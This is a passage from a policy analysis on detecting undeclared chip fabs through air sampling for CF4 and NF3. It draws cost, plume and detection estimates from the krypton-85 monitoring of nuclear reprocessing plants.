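The best price list is in the Ozone Secretariat's *Updates to the cost estimates associated with enhancing regional atmospheric monitoring* (2025), which gives a low and a high price for each item. For a station that measures the air every two hours and has a 30 m tower, the items add up to between $530,000 and $1.2 million to build and between $120,000 and $300,000 a year to run. The largest item in the low estimate is the instrument, at $400,000. Salaries make up more than half of the running costs.

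| Network | To build | To run, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 125 stations (Fab 8, 10 million km²) | $66–150 million | $15–38 million |
| 3,000 stations (small fab, 10 million km²) | $1.6–3.6 billion | $360–910 million |
| 110 stations (small fab, Germany) | $58–130 million | $13–33 million |
| 40 stations (small fab, North Korea) | $21–48 million | $5–12 million |

These totals all use the lower threshold and leave out the cost of choosing sites, training staff and running the inversions. The Secretariat also priced stations for gases that the Montreal Protocol controls, and an instrument that can trap CF4 and NF3 may cost more. The Multilateral Fund's budget comes to about $3.1 million for each pilot station, including preparation and training, compared with $1.1–2.7 million in the price list for building a station and running it for five years.

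Flasks cost less to set up than an on-site instrument but more per measurement. A site where someone fills a flask by hand every day costs $110,000 to $670,000 to set up and $98,000 to $186,000 a year to run. It yields 440 samples a year, compared with about 4,400 from an on-site instrument, so each flask sample costs six to eight times as much.

Flasks may also have to cross borders for analysis. In a pilot project on Bhola Island in Bangladesh, the University of Dhaka collected air from 2023 to 2025 and the University of Bristol analysed it. The Ozone Secretariat's *Issues for discussion by and information for the attention of the Thirty-Seventh Meeting* (2025) lists among the lessons the need for a willing local partner and for help in getting flasks through customs. A state hiding a chip factory could easily prevent local cooperation and hold up the flasks at customs.

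For Fab 8, money would not be the main obstacle, since a single modern fab costs billions of dollars. A network of 125 stations in China would still have to distinguish the fab's emissions from those of smelters and declared factories, which the estimate does not account for.

### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear experts have studied a similar idea for decades. To extract plutonium for a bomb, a reprocessing plant cuts up used reactor fuel and dissolves it. This releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas with a half-life of 10.8 years. Krypton hardly reacts with anything, so ordinary filters do not stop it and rain does not wash it out.

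Krypton-85 was useful to intelligence agencies early in the Cold War, when there was little of it in the air. British aircraft flew secretly over the Soviet Union and brought back bottles of air, as Schoeppner describes in *Remote detection of undeclared reprocessing* (2018). In the 1980s, independent American scientists estimated total Soviet plutonium production from published krypton measurements. They could do this because the United States and the Soviet Union had released most of the gas, and the scientists knew roughly how much was American.

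Finding one secret plant is a different task. In 1997 the Additional Protocol, a new model agreement for nuclear inspections, allowed for wide-area environmental sampling, which means collecting air, water or soil over a large area to look for undeclared nuclear activity. Two years later STR-321, a study for the IAEA, found that air samples were more likely than soil or water to reveal a plant, and that reprocessing would be easier to detect than most other nuclear activities. It also found that a network could be very expensive, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *Toward Nuclear Disarmament* (2021).

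Schoeppner collects estimates of the smallest rate of plutonium separation that krypton-85 would reliably reveal at several distances:

| Distance from the plant | Smallest detectable rate (plutonium per week) | Plant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 km | 2 g | Karlsruhe, Germany |
| 5 km | 40 g | Karlsruhe |
| 40 km | 200 g | Karlsruhe |
| 60 km | 6,300 g | Tokai, Japan |
| 130 km | 1,000 g | Karlsruhe |

The IAEA considers 8 kg of plutonium enough for a first bomb, so a plant separating 1 kg a week would need about two months. The poor result at Tokai shows how much local winds matter.

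Even a known reprocessing plant can be hard to monitor from abroad. Schoeppner estimates that a detector in south-western Jordan would detect reprocessing at Dimona, in Israel, on about 10 percent of days if the plant separated 18 kg of plutonium a year. Krypton from North Korea's plant at Yongbyon would probably not be detectable outside the country. In Pyongyang, about 100 km away, it would be detectable on about 15 percent of the days when it was released, if the plant separated 8 kg of plutonium every two months.

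For plants at unknown locations, Schoeppner considers a network covering Europe with stations 300 km apart, about the same spacing as for Fab 8, and judges it too expensive. By comparison, 40 stations are enough to monitor the whole world for radioactive xenon from nuclear tests. Xenon decays within days or weeks, so it does not build up in the air. Krypton-85 lasts long enough to accumulate, and a small plant's plume becomes indistinguishable from the background within a few hundred kilometres.

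Declared plants created that background, and they also release fresh plumes that look like those from a secret plant. Schoeppner considers a search of Europe virtually impossible because of the large plants at La Hague in France and Sellafield in Britain. Operators could publish their releases hour by hour so that analysts could subtract them, but they have been reluctant to do so.

If all declared reprocessing stopped, the background would slowly decay. After 30 years, a search would need only about a tenth as many samples as now. A treaty that banned both civilian and military reprocessing would therefore be easier to verify.

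Schoeppner's cheaper alternative is to send aircraft to collect air at random locations. They only have to detect a plant before it has separated enough plutonium for a bomb. In a region of 10 million square kilometres, about 50 samples a day would give a 90 percent chance of finding a plant that separates 8 kg a month. A plant that takes a year to separate 8 kg would require 150 samples a day, because its plume is much smaller. Covering North Korea would take two or three samples a day.

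According to the Federal Foreign Office, the IAEA did not use wide-area sampling as of 2021, and its Board of Governors would have to approve the method first. Inspectors instead routinely wipe surfaces inside nuclear facilities and test the wipes for traces of nuclear material. This is cheap and effective, but it requires access to the site.

### Random air samples for fabs

The same method can be applied to CF4. The chance that one random sample catches the plume is the area of the detectable plume divided by the area of the search. In the box model the plume is a triangle one fifth as wide as it is long, which gives 4,000 square kilometres for Fab 8 and 160 for the small fab. For a 90 percent chance of at least one detection:

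*samples = 2.3 × search area ÷ plume area*

In an area of 10 million square kilometres, finding Fab 8 would take about 5,800 samples, or 16 a day for a year. Finding the small fab would take about 144,000, or nearly 400 a day. At the Ozone Secretariat's prices of $160 to $250 per sample, the laboratory work would cost around $1 million for Fab 8 and $23–36 million for the small fab. Flights would cost extra, but for the small fab the total could still be much lower than the cost of 3,000 stations.

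The weak point in these numbers is the assumption that a laboratory can measure CF4 in a flask as precisely as an AGAGE station measures it in outdoor air. At the 1 percent precision of China's flask samples, the detectable plume from Fab 8 would shrink to 90 square kilometres, and the search would take about 700 samples a day.

A year may also be too long, because the small fab could make chips equivalent to 10,000 H100s in six weeks. Finding it that quickly would take about 3,400 samples a day. But a new fab would probably spend months on test wafers before making many working chips, which would give the search more time.

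### Where the comparison with krypton fails

Abatement is the most important difference between krypton and fab gases. Engineers have captured 99 percent or more of the krypton in trials, but the equipment is costly and can release a large amount of the gas at once if it fails. Schoeppner knows of no reprocessing plant that has installed it to avoid detection. The operator of an undeclared fab can buy abatement equipment that declared fabs already use.

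Krypton-85 also has very few sources. Schoeppner's list of the world's reprocessing plants has 18 entries, including some that have closed or not yet opened. An unexplained plume of krypton-85 is therefore strong evidence of reprocessing, whereas CF4 could come from any of many factories and smelters.

The CF4 background will not decay on any useful timescale either, so closing every declared source would remove the competing plumes but would not lower the background.

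In one respect, fabs are easier to monitor than reprocessing plants, which can store their gas and release it when the forecast shows the wind blowing away from the detectors. For this reason, Schoeppner recommends choosing sampling locations at the last moment. A fab normally runs day and night, and stopping it whenever the wind blew toward the detectors would ruin much of its production.

### Measurements from outside the country

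A state without permission to enter can use stations in neighbouring countries, aircraft over the sea and satellites. The stations work only if the fab is close to the border, within about 40 km for the small fab.

Aircraft have a similar limit. National airspace ends 12 nautical miles (22 km) from the coast, so an aircraft offshore could detect the small fab only within about 16 km of the sea. It could detect Fab 8 up to about 180 km inland. The crew would have to fly low, since the gas stays mostly in the bottom kilometre or so of the air. They would also have to collect air in flasks, because a plane crosses an 8 km wide plume in about two minutes, too quickly for a Medusa to measure it.

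Satellites cannot detect a fab by its CF4. In a 5 m/s wind, Fab 8 would add about 0.2 percent to the CF4 above a 10 km by 10 km square. That is barely more than a Medusa's measurement error, and a satellite has to measure the gas through the whole atmosphere. Even methane, which is about 20,000 times more abundant, can be measured by satellite only to within around 1 percent. Satellites that measure CF4 are useful for tracking its global level.

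### Checking one suspected site

A suspicion from satellite images or an informant makes the task much easier, because close to a fab the gas has hardly begun to spread. Suppose the plume is one fifth as wide as the distance it has travelled, and equally deep until it reaches the usual mixing height of 1,000 m. With a 5 m/s wind, the rises in ppt would be:

| Distance downwind | Fab 8, CF4 | Small fab, CF4 | Small fab with 99% abatement, CF4 | Small fab with 99% abatement, NF3 |
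|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 m | 6,400 | 1,200 | 23 | 10 |
| 1 km | 400 | 76 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 5 km | 16 | 3 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

These are rough figures, and a plume from a rooftop chimney could pass over somebody standing at the fence. But the figures suggest that a Medusa-quality measurement within a kilometre or so would detect the fab even with 99 percent abatement. At 250 m, the NF3 level would be more than three times the baseline.

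A practical test could be to fill two flasks at the same time, one upwind of the site and one downwind, on ten different days. Subtracting each upwind measurement from its downwind pair would remove the baseline and most of the gas from distant smelters. At the prices above, analysing the 20 flasks would cost $3,200 to $5,000. Drones could help find the plume by collecting samples, since a Medusa needs only two litres of air.

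Portable instruments give immediate results but are far less sensitive. In 2022 and 2023, the US branch of the Environmental Investigation Agency took an infrared analyser to two American chemical plants and measured the air 200 to 260 m downwind. From outside a Honeywell plant in Louisiana, the team detected three CFCs and several other fluorinated gases, including two that the company had not reported for that year.

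The analyser's detection limits for those gases were between about 18 and 155 parts per billion. The table puts Fab 8's CF4 at only 6.4 parts per billion at that distance, but brief peaks may be higher. The same calculation for two of the Honeywell plant's CFCs, using its reported 2021 emissions, gives only a sixth to a thirteenth of the highest readings. If Fab 8's peaks exceeded the calculated value by the same factor, they would reach roughly 40 to 80 parts per billion, and the analyser might detect them. It would probably miss the small fab. The agency did not report finding any of the four fab gases, so its results do not show how well the instrument measures them.

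Infrared cameras are less promising. Electricity companies use them to find SF6 leaking from switchgear, where nearly pure gas escapes through a small hole, but a fab's exhaust is far more dilute.

Close sampling could also help to tell a chip fab from a display factory. The etching gases that are too dilute to be useful 30 km from Fab 8 would be much more concentrated 250 m away, at about 1 ppt for hexafluorobutadiene and nearly 40 ppt for fluoromethane. A laboratory would learn more about the factory by measuring these gases as well as CF4 and NF3 in the same flasks.

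All this depends on getting close to the site. STR-321 assumed that the host country would cooperate and that its officials would accompany the inspectors. Intelligence agencies have sometimes got close without such cooperation. In the 1990s, Russia put American detection equipment in its embassy in Pyongyang, apparently to measure krypton-85. An air-sampling flask is easier to hide than a krypton detector, but a state would probably keep foreigners well away from a secret fab.

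An agreement could allow inspectors to take air samples outside the fence of any suspected site. A state might accept this more readily than a visit inside, especially at a military base. The agreement would have to let inspectors return at short notice, because the operator could stop the machines for a day or two, and a clean sample would then prove little.
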